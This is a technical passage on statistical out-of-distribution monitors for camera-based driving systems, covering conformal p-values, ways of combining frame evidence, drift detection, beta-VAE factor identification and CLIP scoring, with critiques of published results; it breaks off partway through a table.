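With m = 1,000 calibration images, a frame that scores higher than all of them has a p-value of 1/1,001, or about 0.001, the lowest possible. A frame that scores near the middle has a p-value of about 0.5. The monitor flags the frame if p is below ε, the false-alarm rate the designer chose.

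The bound on false alarms follows from the new score's rank among the calibration scores. If all 1,001 scores are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new score has the same chance of taking any rank from 1 to 1,001. With ε = 0.01, the monitor flags the frame only if its score is among the ten highest, which has a probability of 10/1,001, just under 1%. This argument requires no other assumptions about the images or the monitored network. The 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. With 1,000 independent images, the true rate for any one set typically differs from it by about 0.3 percentage points.

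The bound holds for any score, so it does not limit how many shifts the monitor misses. A monitor that ignored the camera and drew its scores at random would satisfy the bound, but it would flag only 1% of the frames that show a cyclist. Detection depends entirely on the score. If a distant cyclist raises the SSIM distance only from 0.20 to 0.22, and a tenth of the calibration images score above 0.22, the frame's p-value is about 0.1 and the monitor does not flag it.

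### Combining the frames of a window

Most monitors combine the p-values of several frames. *Fisher's method*, the classic way to do this, adds up their logarithms:

X = −2 Σ ln pᵢ

For n independent, uniformly distributed p-values, X follows a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* notes that the error rate is guaranteed only if the p-values are independent. For six frames and a 1% false-alarm rate, the cutoff for X is 26.2. If the six frames are practically identical and share one p-value, p, then X is −12 ln p. This exceeds 26.2 whenever p is below 0.11, so the false-alarm rate is 11% instead of 1%. Frames taken a twentieth of a second apart are close to this case.

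Yang and colleagues therefore use the *harmonic mean p-value*. Wilson (2019), in *The harmonic mean p-value for combining dependent tests*, proposed it for problems such as genetic studies, which run millions of correlated tests. With equal weights, the formula is:

p_agg = n / Σ (1/pᵢ)

Combining six copies of the same p-value gives that same p-value, so repetition doesn't create false confidence. Small p-values dominate the result because 1/p is large when p is small.

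Take a window of six frames in which one has a p-value of 0.001 and the other five have 0.5. The harmonic mean is 6/(1,000 + 5 × 2), or about 0.006. The monitor compares it with a critical value ξ slightly below ε, which it finds by solving:

ε = ∫ f(x | ln n + 0.874, π/2) dx, integrated from 1/ξ to infinity

Here f is the density of the Landau distribution, which is skewed with a very heavy right tail and approximates the distribution of 1/p_agg. The two numbers after the bar set its location and scale. For n = 6 and ε = 0.01, ξ is about 0.0094. The window's value of 0.006 is lower, so one frame is enough for an alarm.

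The strange frame is only just enough to raise an alarm. If a single calibration image had scored at least as high, the frame's p-value would be 0.002 and the harmonic mean would be 0.012, too high for an alarm. In a window of ten frames, even the lowest possible p-value gives a harmonic mean of 0.0098, which is slightly too high. With 4,000 calibration images instead of 1,000, one frame could again raise an alarm in a ten-frame window, because the lowest possible p-value would be four times smaller. Yang and colleagues wait for a full window before any alarm to avoid over-sensitivity to one frame, but the wait doesn't prevent this at their main setting of six frames and 1,000 calibration images. In ordinary driving at 20 frames a second, a p-value of 0.001 should occur about once every 50 seconds. Each one stays in the window for six frames, so isolated odd frames can by themselves cause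 alarms in 0.6% of windows, more than half of the permitted 1%.

A rule that counts flagged frames gives a different result for the example window. If the monitor flags frames with p below 0.01 and raises an alarm when at least five of six frames are flagged, the window has one flag and causes no alarm. This rule's false-alarm rate is also easy to bound. Under ordinary conditions, the average number of flags per window is at most 6 × 0.01 = 0.06, so at most 0.06/5, or 1.2%, of windows can have five or more flags, however strongly the frames depend on one another. The 2022 monitor's counting rule lacks this bound because its single-frame flags had no known false-alarm rate.

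### Martingales and the cumulative sum

Another approach treats the p-values as the outcomes of a betting game. For some number s between 0 and 1, the monitor multiplies its stake by s·p^(s−1) after each p-value. This factor is large when p is small and below 1 when p is large, and for uniform p-values it averages exactly 1. The game is then fair, and the gambler's money is a *martingale*, a sequence whose expected next value equals its current value. A gambler who starts with one unit in a fair game reaches C units with a probability of at most 1/C, so a stake of 100 is strong evidence that the p-values are not uniform. To avoid having to choose s, the *simple mixture martingale* averages over all its values:

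M = ∫₀¹ Πᵢ s·pᵢ^(s−1) ds

The table applies each rule to the window from the example and to a window of six moderately odd frames.

| Rule | One frame at 0.001, five at 0.5 | Six frames at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher's method, alarm below 0.01 | 0.054, no alarm | 0.000005, alarm |
| Harmonic mean, alarm below 0.0094 | 0.006, alarm | 0.02, no alarm |
| Mixture martingale, alarm at 100 | 1.6, no alarm | about 2,900, alarm |
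| Five of six frames with p below 0.01 | one flag, no alarm | no flags, no alarm |

The right response to the second window depends on how similar its frames are. Six values of 0.02 would be extraordinary if the frames were independent, but if they are near-copies of one frame, they amount to a single event that ordinary driving produces one time in fifty, and the harmonic mean counts them as one.

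*Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022) uses the mixture martingale in two monitors for the braking car. The first uses a network trained to map ordinary images near a central point, and scores each frame in a sliding window by its distance from that point. The second works on a single frame. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, produces several slightly different copies of the frame, and each copy's reconstruction error yields a p-value.

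The copies all come from one frame, so they are not separate evidence. If six copies each have a p-value of 0.02, M is about 2,900, although an ordinary frame scores that high one time in fifty. In 2021 Cai and colleagues described such p-values as independent and uniform. According to the 2022 paper they are neither, and the same holds for frames in the sliding window. Cai and Koutsoukos chose a ten-frame window because they found that the correlation between scores falls below 0.1 after about nine frames. But that is how far apart two frames must be to count as nearly independent. Neighbours inside the window are still strongly related, so a designer who wanted near-independent evidence would have to use only every tenth frame, or two a second.

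The autoencoder monitor adds a *cumulative sum* (CUSUM), which accumulates evidence over time:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + M_t − δ)

The alarm sounds when S_t exceeds a threshold τ. The constant δ lowers the sum during ordinary driving, and in practice log M replaces M because M can be very large. One published setting is δ = 6 and τ = 156. With these values, if log M is 20 for one frame and then returns to 0, the sum rises to 14 and is back at zero three frames later. If log M stays at 20, the sum passes 156 after 12 frames, or 0.6 seconds.

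Cai and Koutsoukos tested the monitors on 200 simulated runs, 108 ordinary and 92 with rain heavier than the training range. In one group of settings, each setting gave at most two false alarms and missed no rainy runs. In another group, tuned to give no false alarms, each setting missed up to two rainy runs. The average delay ranged from 12 to 24 frames. They had searched for values of δ and τ that kept both delay and false alarms low, so these rates are measured and not guaranteed. Their formula for p leaves out the +1 in the numerator. A frame stranger than every calibration example therefore has a p-value of 0, which makes the martingale infinite, so an implementation needs the +1 or another lower bound on p.

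### What 1 percent means on the road

Yang and colleagues tested their bound by randomly splitting recordings of ordinary driving into calibration and test sets and measuring the share of six-frame test windows that the monitor flagged. They did this for values of ε from 0.01 to 0.2 in steps of 0.01. The average share over ten splits stayed at or below ε. Individual splits can still exceed ε, which matters because a deployed car has only one calibration set. The ten splits also draw on the same small pool of simulated drives, so they are weaker evidence than ten new sets of recordings would be.

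With ε = 0.01, the monitor raised no alarm in 26 ordinary recordings and detected every recording with heavy rain, fog, snow, darkness or a bicycle. If the ordinary recordings were about as long as the training ones, they contained roughly 3,000 windows, and the bound would have allowed 30 of them to be flagged. An autoencoder monitor trained on the same data raised two false alarms but reacted faster to snow, with an average delay of 1.3 time steps against 6.0. Yang and colleagues attribute their monitor's longer delay to its having to wait for a full window.

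An hour of driving at 20 windows a second contains 72,000 windows, so a rate of 1% permits up to 720 flagged windows an hour on average. Neighbouring windows share five of their six frames, so flags come in runs. If each run lasts six windows, 720 flags amount to 120 alarms, or one every 30 seconds, and an operator would soon stop paying attention. Some published settings are looser. In a test with lines painted on the road to mislead a steering network, Yang and colleagues set ε to 0.05 or 0.07. The monitor detected all 105 altered runs and gave warning an average of about 60 frames before a crash. But at that simulator's 10 frames a second, a rate of 7% permits up to 2,520 flagged windows an hour on average.

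A designer can instead bound the chance of a false alarm over a whole journey, but this requires a much larger calibration set. To keep the chance of any false alarm in an hour below 1%, it is enough to divide 1% by 72,000, the number of images in an hour, which gives an ε of about 0.00000014. Since no p-value can be lower than 1/(m + 1), the calibration set would need more than seven million ordinary images. Collecting them would take 100 hours of continuous driving, and they would also have to be exchangeable with the new images.

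The bound concerns departures from the training data, whether or not they are dangerous. Yang and colleagues also tested the monitor on a one-tenth-scale car that steers by laser scanner. Its controller was trained in simulation, where the laser beams never reflect off shiny walls. With ε = 0.0005 and windows of 20 scans, the monitor warned of 75% of the crashes, about 14 time steps ahead on average, while 17.5% of the runs it flagged ended without a crash. Those needless warnings don't violate the bound, because the training data contained no real reflections.

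### Correlated frames and the strength of the guarantee

The 2024 paper's first theorem states that false alarms stay below ε when the monitor compares the harmonic mean with ε itself. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sub-uniformity of harmonic mean p-values*, prove that this is false at every level, even for independent p-values. Their simplest proof uses *Simes' method*, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the i-th by n/i, and takes the minimum. For independent p-values, the Simes value is exactly uniform. The harmonic mean is never larger than the Simes value, so it falls below any threshold at least as often. The published algorithm avoids this error because it uses ξ instead of ε. The difference is small here anyway, since with six independent frames a threshold of 0.01 would give a false-alarm rate of about 1.06%.

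Dependence between frames causes more trouble. Wilson described the harmonic mean as robust to positive dependence, which is the kind that neighbouring frames have. A year later, Wilson, Wang and Rustamov (2020) were more cautious in *Generalized mean p-values for combining dependent tests*, writing that the theory behind the thresholds formally assumes independence but has "a degree of robustness to dependence". A genetics paper, *Haplotype based testing for a better understanding of the selective architecture*, cites a proof that some forms of dependence break the error bound, but reports no large violations in its own scenarios. None of these sources concerns video, so how well ξ works for neighbouring frames has to be tested in experiments such as the ten splits.

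The harmonic mean of six frames' p-values can fall below 0.0094 only if at least one of the p-values does. However the frames depend on one another, that happens in at most 6 × 0.94%, or 5.6%, of ordinary windows, which gives a crude limit on the false-alarm rate. A designer who wanted a firm 1% could use ε/6 as the threshold, but then even three frames stranger than every calibration image would not trigger the alarm if the other three were ordinary. Chen and colleagues mention a correction that grows only with the logarithm of n, though they describe the resulting tests as very conservative. They recommend Simes' method or the similar Cauchy combination, which other researchers have shown to be valid under various forms of dependence. In the worked example, the Simes value is 6 × 0.001 = 0.006, so that window would still trigger an alarm.

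The individual p-values are valid only if the new frame is exchangeable with the calibration images, and no combining rule can fix them if it isn't. Yang and colleagues drew their 1,000 calibration images from about 20 recordings. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the score depends only on the weather and stays constant throughout a drive. The 1,000 images then have only 20 different scores. A new ordinary drive has a 1/21 (4.8%) chance of scoring higher than all of them, in which case every frame in it gets a p-value of 0.001. Almost 5% of ordinary drives would set off the alarm from beginning to end, although the designer had asked for 1%. Real scores also vary within a drive, so the effect should be weaker, but adding more images from the same 20 recordings would not remove it. The strict remedy is to calibrate with one image per drive, which takes at least 100 drives for an ε of 0.01.

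### Slow drift over a deployment

In *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022) accept this restriction and count each episode, such as one taxi run along a runway, as a single data point. They argue that several unusual frames from the same run may be no stronger evidence of a shift than one. Their method is meant to detect gradual change across many runs, such as a slowly degrading camera, rather than to trigger an emergency response within a run.

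The method trains a small network to look at two images and pick the more recent one. After each run, the monitor pairs an image from that run with an older image held back from training, and the network makes its choice. If nothing has changed, the network can only guess and is right half the time, however it was trained. After n runs with S correct choices, the evidence is:

M_n = e^S / ((1 + e)/2)^n

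A correct choice multiplies M by 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54. These average to 1, so M is a martingale as long as each choice is equally likely to be right or wrong. The alarm sounds when M reaches 100, which takes at least 13 correct choices. After each test, the new image is added to the recent examples and the network trains a little further, so it can learn to recognise unforeseen changes. An update took less than two seconds on a laptop.

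The chance that M ever reaches 100 without a shift is at most 1%, however many runs the aircraft makes. This bound covers the whole deployment, while the memory monitor's bound applies to each window. Of 300 simulated trials without a shift, two (0.67%) gave a false alarm.

Luo and colleagues tested their method on simulated aircraft taxiing as day turned to evening. Over 100 trials, it raised the alarm after an average of 14.5 evening runs, close to the minimum of 13, and never missed the change. A conformal martingale based on the nearest training image needed 161 runs and missed the change in 34 trials. A version that compared features from a pretrained network instead of pixels needed 37 runs and missed the change in one trial. In a laboratory test, a floating robot repeatedly tried to dock with a visual target, and experimenters covered slightly more of the target after each attempt.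 The method raised the alarm at attempt 21, and the robot first failed at attempt 30. Neither conformal martingale had raised an alarm by then.

Luo and colleagues point out that no such test can guarantee when it will detect a shift, because a small enough change looks like chance for a long time. The formula also delays detection after a long normal period. A correct choice followed by a wrong one reduces M to 79% of its earlier value, so after 100 ordinary runs with 50 correct choices, M has fallen to about 0.000006. The network would then have to be right 44 times in a row for M to reach 100, compared with 13 times when M starts at 1. Resetting M to 1 at intervals would restore the speed, but each restart carries its own 1% risk of a false alarm, so the bound would no longer cover the whole deployment. A fleet can shorten the wait, because every aircraft contributes runs and a change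 that affects all of them produces evidence many times faster.

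## Identifying which factor has changed

An operator can learn from a p-value of 0.001 that a frame is unusual, but not why. The memory monitor's red pixels can locate a cyclist, but rain, fog and darkness alter the whole image, so for these shifts it is more useful to name the factor. For example, if a monitor reports heavy rain, the car can switch to a controller that uses radar instead of the camera. Several groups have tried to identify the factor with a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), a probabilistic type of autoencoder.

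### Two scores from one network

A VAE has two parts. The encoder turns an image x into n *latent variables*, giving each one a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The decoder draws a value z for each variable from these distributions and rebuilds the image. Training minimises this loss:

Loss = −E[log p(x|z)] + β Σᵢ KLᵢ

The first term is low when the copy resembles the original. The second contains the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of each variable, which measures how far its distribution is from a standard normal distribution:

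KLᵢ = ½(μᵢ² + σᵢ² − ln σᵢ² − 1)

A variable that does not depend on the image has μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input, so its divergence is 0. Any variable that carries information about the image adds to the loss. An ordinary VAE has β = 1.

The simplest score is the reconstruction error, which Cai and Koutsoukos used for the braking car. A network that has learned to reconstruct only familiar images tends to reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly. *Variational Autoencoder for Classification and Regression for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos, 2022) extends this score to the learned component's output by replacing the standard normal distribution with one that depends on the predicted distance. The error can then also rise when the image and the prediction don't match. In either version, fog and a bicycle may produce the same total error. A map of the error can show where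 the reconstruction fails, but it doesn't identify the cause.

A single variable's divergence can indicate a cause if the variable follows one factor. Suppose a variable follows rain, with σ fixed at 0.5 and μ rising from −1 in dry weather to 1 in the heaviest rain of the training data. Its divergence is at most 0.82 on training images. If heavier rain pushes μ to 3, the divergence rises to 4.82. If the variable for brightness stays in its usual range, the monitor can report rain as the factor that changed.

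The score grows only towards the extremes, so if the training data contained dry weather and heavy rain but nothing in between, moderate rain would put μ near 0 and receive the lowest score. Squaring μ also removes its sign, so a monitor that reports only the divergence cannot distinguish too much rain from too little.

### How β separates the factors

*Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab et al., 2021) describes a monitor that depends on *disentanglement*, meaning that each latent variable responds to only one factor. A β-VAE encourages this by setting β above 1, which increases the penalty on the information the latent variables carry about the input.

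An idealised case shows why a heavier penalty on divergence can separate factors. Suppose that rain and brightness vary independently and follow standard normal distributions, and that the decoder needs rain to within 0.1 and brightness to within 0.5 to rebuild the images well. A variable that carries a factor with a precision of σ has an average divergence of −ln σ, so two separate variables have a total divergence of 2.3 + 0.7 = 3.0. If each variable instead holds an equal mixture of both factors, both variables need a precision of 0.1 to recover the rain accurately enough, and the total is 4.6. The penalty is β times the total divergence, so a larger β increases the advantage of separate variables. But if both factors need a precision of 0.1, separate and mixed variables have the same total divergence, and no value of β favours separation.

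A very large β removes useful information as well. In the experiments by Ramakrishna and colleagues, the latent variables became uninformative at β = 1.9. The designer therefore has to search for a good combination of β and n, and needs a measure of disentanglement to guide the search. They use the *mutual information gap* (MIG):

MIG = average over factors f of [I(L₁; f) − I(L₂; f)] / H(f)

Here L₁ is the variable that carries the most information about factor f, L₂ is the runner-up, and H(f) is the entropy of the factor. Suppose rain has three equally likely levels, so its entropy is 1.58 bits. If the best variable carries 1.2 bits of information about rain and the runner-up carries 0.2, the gap for rain is 1.0/1.58, or 0.63. A gap of 1 would mean that one variable carries all the information about the factor and no other variable carries any.

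Each trial trains a new β-VAE and computes its MIG. Bayesian optimisation uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings. It took about 14 hours to settle on 30 variables and β = 1.4, while a full grid search took more than seven days to reach the same result.

The network the search selected had a MIG of only 0.0018, which indicates almost no disentanglement by this measure. For a factor with three equally likely levels, a gap of that size means that the most informative latent variable carries only about 0.003 bits more information about the factor than the second most informative one. Ramakrishna and colleagues call their latent space "partially disentangled", but this description relies more on plots that show a few informative variables clustered apart from the rest than on the MIG. Informative variables can form such a cluster even if each of them mixes several factors.

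### Matching variables to rain and brightness

The network doesn't label its variables, so the designer must find which one responds to rain. Ramakrishna and colleagues sort their simulated training scenes into partitions. One contains scenes with rain levels of 5, 40 and 50%, and another contains scenes with brightness levels of 9, 25 and 40%. For each variable, the algorithm measures how much the divergence changes between consecutive frames, averages these changes over each scene, and computes the variance of these averages across the partition's scenes. The variable with the highest variance becomes the *reasoner* for the partition's factor.

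For rain, variable 2 had the highest value (0.09), followed by variable 25 (0.06). For brightness, variable 25 had the highest value (0.16), and variable 2 had a value of 0.07. Variable 2, which was chosen for rain, therefore responds almost as strongly in the brightness partition as in the rain partition. The names "rain" and "brightness" describe the strongest association in each partition, and both variables probably carry some of both factors.

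Comparing consecutive frames is also a problem because rain and brightness appear to stay constant within each training scene. A variable that tracked the rain level perfectly would then never change within a scene, and the algorithm would rank it last. The algorithm instead selects variables whose change between frames depends on the weather. This change may be a usable proxy, since moving raindrops make successive frames differ, but comparing scene averages directly would be a simpler way to test whether a variable is associated with rain or brightness.

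The overall detector averages the divergences of five variables that respond in either partition. The detector and the two reasoners each use the alarm procedure that Cai and Koutsoukos introduced for the braking car, converting their scores into p-values, then a martingale over 20 frames, then a cumulative sum. The monitor can therefore report a change in rain, brightness, or both, or an unfamiliar scene for which neither factor is responsible.

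### Results on simulated and real roads

Ramakrishna and colleagues tested this monitor on a simulated car that steers from camera images. When the rain rose from 40 to 60%, beyond the training maximum of 50%, the overall detector and the rain reasoner raised alarms, but the brightness reasoner did not. When brightness rose instead, only the brightness reasoner responded of the two, and a rise in both triggered both reasoners. On a road with unfamiliar buildings and traffic lights, the overall detector raised an alarm but neither reasoner did. By contrast, a pair of separate rain and brightness detectors raised false alarms on the same road.

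The reasoners were less reliable on the new road than this pattern suggests. Ramakrishna and colleagues report that the monitor ruled out rain and brightness there with a precision of 46%. Their formula for precision divides the correct detections by all the true cases, which is usually called recall. If they applied the formula as printed, the monitor gave the right answer for fewer than half of the new-road frames.

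The comparison between encoders gives some support to the search for disentanglement. The selected network had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 97% and detected at least 96% of cases for each of the two factors. An ordinary VAE with β = 1 and five selected variables had an F1 score of 96%, but its detection rate for the factor it detected less reliably was only 63%. Another network, with β = 1.5 and 40 variables, reached only 35% on this measure. These figures come from five scenes, so the differences between encoders could depend heavily on which scenes were chosen.

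Using five variables instead of all 30 reduced the processing time on one processor core from about 400 ms to 74 ms, just within the 77 ms between frames. The detector raised its alarm after an average of 12.6 frames, or almost one second. The test car moved at 0.5 m/s and covered about half a metre in that time, whereas a car at 100 km/h would cover 27 m.

A smaller test used nuImages, a collection of real street photographs. The factors were the number of pedestrians and the amount of traffic, and the training images contained both. In one test scene of 70 images, mostly without pedestrians, the detector flagged 65 images and the pedestrian reasoner flagged 61. In the ordinary scene, the traffic reasoner falsely flagged two of 30 images. Ramakrishna and colleagues call these results preliminary. Their matching procedure depends on image sequences in which one factor changes while the others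 stay similar, and they had difficulty finding real ones.

### Why images alone don't fix the meaning of a variable

The main objection to this approach applies when the model is trained without labels. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that such training cannot guarantee disentanglement without *inductive biases*, which are assumptions built into the model and the data that favour some solutions over others.

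Two factors are enough to see the difficulty. Let r be rain and b be brightness, again independent and normally distributed. Now define two mixtures:

u = (r + b)/√2 and v = (r − b)/√2

The variables u and v are also independent and have standard normal distributions. A decoder that receives them can calculate r and b and draw exactly the same images. The training images therefore contain nothing that identifies r and b as the right pair. If the rain rose by 4 units, however, u and v would both shift by 2.8, so a monitor built on them, unlike one built on r and b, would report changes in two factors when only the rain had changed.

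The penalty in a β-VAE is an inductive bias, and as the earlier calculation showed, it can favour separate variables when reconstruction requires one factor more precisely than the other. But the precision needed to reconstruct pixels has little to do with the categories people use. For example, light rain may change fewer pixels than the position of a large building does.

Locatello and colleagues also conclude from their experiments that designers apparently cannot identify well-disentangled models without some supervision. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) also reports that the results of unsupervised training vary considerably with the settings and the random seed. Ramakrishna and colleagues partly address the need for supervision by using rain and brightness labels to select the encoder and match its variables to those factors. But they could only choose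 from the networks that training produced. The highest MIG was 0.0018, so probably none of their candidates had a variable devoted to rain.

Researchers have also not settled whether disentanglement is worth pursuing. Locatello and colleagues found no sign that it reduces the number of examples needed to learn later tasks. *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (2020), which trained 1,080 models on realistic robot images, reports that disentanglement is a good predictor of performance on later tasks with OOD inputs. These findings are compatible because learning from fewer examples and handling unfamiliar inputs are different benefits. Neither study tests whether a person can rely on a disentangled variable to identify the cause of a shift.

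### Using labels during training

A designer who wants a variable for rain can reserve one and train it with labels. This is *weak supervision* if the labels cover only some of the images or are coarse, such as "light" or "heavy".

Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran (2022), in *Out of Distribution Reasoning by Weakly-Supervised Disentangled Logic Variational Autoencoder*, use one variable for rain and another for the simulated city. They aim for partial disentanglement because they think weak supervision cannot fully disentangle data as complex as CARLA's. Their training images show two cities in light or moderate rain. The test images add a third city, heavy rain and dry weather, so too little rain also counts as a shift.

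The rain test may overstate how selective the reasoner is. Rahiminasab and colleagues use 324 images from each of the four training combinations and 162 from each of the other eight, and state that the test contains equal numbers of normal and OOD images. The numbers are equal only if images of the new city in familiar rain count as OOD. If a rain variable mistakenly responded to the unfamiliar city, the test would then count that response as a correct detection.

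*Interpretable Latent Space for Meteorological Out-of-Distribution Detection via Weak Supervision* (Das, Yuhas and colleagues, 2024) focuses on darkness, lightness and rain. Its method assigns one latent variable to a weather factor before training and adds two terms to the VAE's loss. A classification loss encourages the variable to separate the intensity levels, and a positional loss encourages it to place them in increasing order. Without the positional loss, a network could put moderate rain at −2, no rain at 0 and light rain at 2. These values would separate the levels but not show how heavy the rain was. With ordered levels, an operator can read the variable as a rough scale, and rain heavier than any in the training data belongs at the upper end.

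Labeling 25% of the training data was enough to train a variable this way. On CARLA images, Das and colleagues report F1 scores and precision at least 15 points higher than those of existing approaches. They also tested the method on Duckietown, a platform with small robot cars, and generated rain in two ways. The second generator is a useful check because a network can learn what one program's raindrops look like instead of learning to recognize rain in general, though real rain would be a stronger test.

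Training with labels answers the objection about meaning for the labelled factors, since a variable trained on rain levels should follow rain. But other variables may also change with rain, and a wet windscreen, a blurred lens or a snowy road could change the rain variable. When a factor goes beyond its training range, networks often predict a value inside that range, so extreme rain may look like the heaviest rain in the training data.

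Newer work has mainly made such monitors smaller. *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees* (2025) trains a student encoder to imitate the 2022 model by Rahiminasab and colleagues. It reuses the same simulated cities and rain levels to compare the two models fairly, so it adds no evidence about other weather or real roads.

### Autoencoders against stored images

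Yang and colleagues (2024) compared their memory monitor with two autoencoder monitors on the braking system. One was the reconstruction-error monitor that Cai and Koutsoukos introduced in 2020. The other was a β-VAE monitor that predates the one by Ramakrishna and colleagues and scores each image by its KL divergence, without conformal p-values. The table gives each monitor's AUROC in percent and the number of recordings in which it missed the shift.

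| Shift | Memory monitor | Reconstruction error | β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 97.2, missed 0 of 74 | 89.1, missed 0 of 74 | 48.0, missed 74 of 74 |
| Night | 97.5, missed 0 of 27 | 96.4, missed 0 of 27 | 97.5, missed 0 of 27 |
| Fog | 99.7, missed 0 of 27 | 95.5, missed 0 of 27 | 29.1, missed 27 of 27 |
| Snow | 100.0, missed 0 of 27 | 99.0, missed 0 of 27 | 99.2, missed 27 of 27 |
| Bicycle | missed 0 of 27 | missed 0 of 27 | missed 27 of 27 |

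Training either autoencoder took about three hours, while choosing the memories took ten minutes. Once running, the memory monitor took 19 ms per frame, the reconstruction monitor 56 ms and the β-VAE 107 ms. Only the memory monitor kept up with a camera that delivers an image every 50 ms.

The β-VAE's failures on fog and snow have different causes. An AUROC of 29 means that foggy images usually scored as more normal than ordinary ones. This is probably because fog hides detail, which leaves less to encode, so the latent variables move closer to the standard normal distribution and their divergence from it falls. Flagging only high divergence can't correct this, but a monitor that also flagged unusually low values might.

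The β-VAE ranked snowy images above ordinary ones almost perfectly, yet it missed all 27 snowy recordings. This can happen because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while an alarm requires a score to cross a threshold. If ordinary images score between 1 and 2 and snowy ones between 2.5 and 3, the AUROC is 100%, but a threshold of 5 detects none of the snowy images. A designer might choose that threshold to avoid false alarms if a single ordinary image scored 4.9, and one such image among thousands would hardly change the AUROC.

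The β-VAE needs a threshold chosen from validation data. The threshold in this test produced no false alarms in 26 ordinary recordings but missed every rain, fog, snow and bicycle recording, so it was probably far too high for snow. A threshold that flags the highest-scoring 5% of normal images would have caught at least five-sixths of the snowy images. This follows from the AUROC of 99.2%, which means that, on average, only 0.8% of normal images score higher than a snowy one. At most about a sixth of the snowy images can then have 5% or more of the normal images above them. No threshold would have worked for heavy rain, because the β-VAE's scores separated those images from normal ones no better than chance.

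The same type of monitor had the opposite problem on the small car that steers by laser scanner. It warned of 98% of the crashes, but 76% of the runs it flagged ended without one. Flagging all 236 runs would have given a similar figure, about 77%, because only 55 ended in a crash. The β-VAE did better on the misleading painted lines, where it warned an average of 69 frames before a crash, compared with 60 for the memory monitor and 21 for the reconstruction monitor.

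Yang and colleagues developed one of the three methods and chose the settings for all of them, so the large gaps between them may partly reflect tuning. The comparison also measures only detection. The memory monitor can return a similar training image but cannot show that rain has increased, and the experiment did not test whether the β-VAE's variables correctly identify the factor that changed.

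### Explaining a shift between two datasets

A designer often needs to compare whole collections of images instead of judging one frame. For example, if a monitor raises an alarm about slow drift across a fleet, the designer will want to know how this month's drives differ from last year's.

A *two-sample test* checks whether two collections of data come from different distributions. The designer chooses a measure of the difference between them and calculates its value. A program then pools the data, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates the measure, repeating this many times. The p-value is roughly the share of random splits that produce a difference at least as large as the real one. For a single factor such as brightness, a common measure is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, as in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. With 1,000 independent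 images in each collection, a gap of about 0.06 is significant at the 5% level, and with 100,000 in each, the threshold falls to about 0.006. Tests on data from a large fleet will therefore detect significant differences that have no effect on driving. Images from the same drive are not independent, so, as with calibration, the designer should compare whole drives or take one image from each.

A test that detects a difference between two datasets does not describe it. *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts* (2022) notes that the usual next step is to compare the datasets' averages. It proposes to explain the change with a *transport map*, a rule that moves each point of the old dataset so that the result resembles the new one. An unrestricted map could move every point differently, which a person could not understand, so the paper restricts the map in one of two ways. A *k-sparse* map may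 change at most k features. A *k-cluster* map divides the data into k groups and moves all the points in a group by the same amount. In both cases, a smaller k gives a simpler explanation that may fit less well.

An invented example shows what each restriction reveals. Last year's dataset has two night drives, with brightness 20 and 30, and two day drives, with brightness 70 and 80. All four have a rain level of 10. In this year's dataset, the night drives have brightness 30 and 40, the day drives have brightness 60 and 70, and the rain level is always 12. Matching each old drive with its new counterpart gives an average squared distance of 10² + 2² = 104. The table shows how much of this distance each explanation removes.

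| Explanation | What moves | Distance removed |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in averages | Brightness unchanged, rain +2 | 4% |
| 1-sparse map | Brightness only: 20→30, 30→40, 70→60, 80→70 | 96% |
| 2-cluster map | Night: brightness +10, rain +2. Day: brightness −10, rain +2 | 100% |

The averages suggest a slight increase in rain but don't show the main change, because the brighter nights cancel out the darker days. The sparse map identifies brightness as the feature that matters. The cluster map shows that brightness changed in opposite directions at night and during the day, which could lead a designer to look for two causes, such as new street lighting and a dirty lens.

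*Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts* recommends sparse maps when a change affects a few features, such as when some sensors in a network register a change in their surroundings. Sparse maps work less well when a population contains groups that respond differently to the same change, as in the paper's example of an advertising campaign. A fleet that operates in several climates could pose the same problem.

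These maps are only as easy to understand as the features they shift. A person learns nothing useful from a change in the brightness of a single pixel, so camera data must first be converted into named quantities such as rain, brightness and distance. Vehicle sensors or human labels can supply some of them. If they come from a β-VAE's latent variables instead, a 1-sparse map may select a variable that mixes rain with brightness, and the designer could look for the wrong cause.

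## Describing unfamiliar scenes in words

A *vision-language model* is a network trained on images together with text. Unlike a detector for rain or brightness, it lets a designer add a factor after training by writing a sentence, such as "a cyclist in the lane ahead". Some of these models score how well a sentence fits an image. Others describe the image, and a language model can then use the description to assess whether the scene is dangerous.

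### Scoring a frame against sentences

CLIP, whose image features appeared earlier as a replacement for pixels, also has a text encoder. During training, it learned to give an image and its caption similar vectors. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) sets out how such a model compares an image x with K written descriptions:

p(yₖ|x) = exp(cos(v, tₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(v, tⱼ)/τ)

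Here v is the image vector, tₖ is the vector for sentence k, and cos is their cosine similarity. The constant τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the result. The table shows invented similarities for two frames, with τ = 0.01.

| Sentence | Cyclist frame: similarity | Cyclist frame: probability | Horse frame: similarity | Horse frame: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
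| A car on the road ahead | 0.25 | 5% | 0.20 | 94% |
| A cyclist in the lane ahead | 0.28 | 95% | 0.17 | 5% |
| Heavy rain on the road | 0.22 | 0.2% | 0.16 | 2% |

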